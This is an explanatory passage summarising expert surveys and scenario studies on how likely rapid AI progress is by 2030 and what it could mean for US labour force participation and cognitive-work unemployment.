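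Another survey comes closer to linking creative milestones to employment. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the economists gave a 47 percent chance of "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI can produce high-quality novels, and a 14 percent chance of "rapid" progress, in which it can produce media of Pulitzer or Grammy calibre. Both scenarios also include advances in research, so the percentages are not forecasts for novels alone.

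The Forecasting Research Institute's own expert panel gave a figure of 23 percent for a similar rapid scenario. According to a correction to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, this figure is the share of the panel that the experts predicted would choose the scenario as the closest match in 2030, even if only some of its claims matched.

Even in the rapid scenario, the economists expected US labour force participation to fall only from about 61.9 percent to 59.3 percent by 2030. Employment could fall more, because participation also counts people who are looking for work. Still, the economists thought AI could write prize-worthy books while most of today's US workers remained in the labour force.

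*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, includes more dramatic results. In its most disruptive scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. That would be a severe crisis, though most cognitive workers would still have jobs. In its modest scenario, unemployment rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. The scenarios illustrate what would follow from different assumptions about AI, and the paper doesn't treat any of them as the expected outcome.
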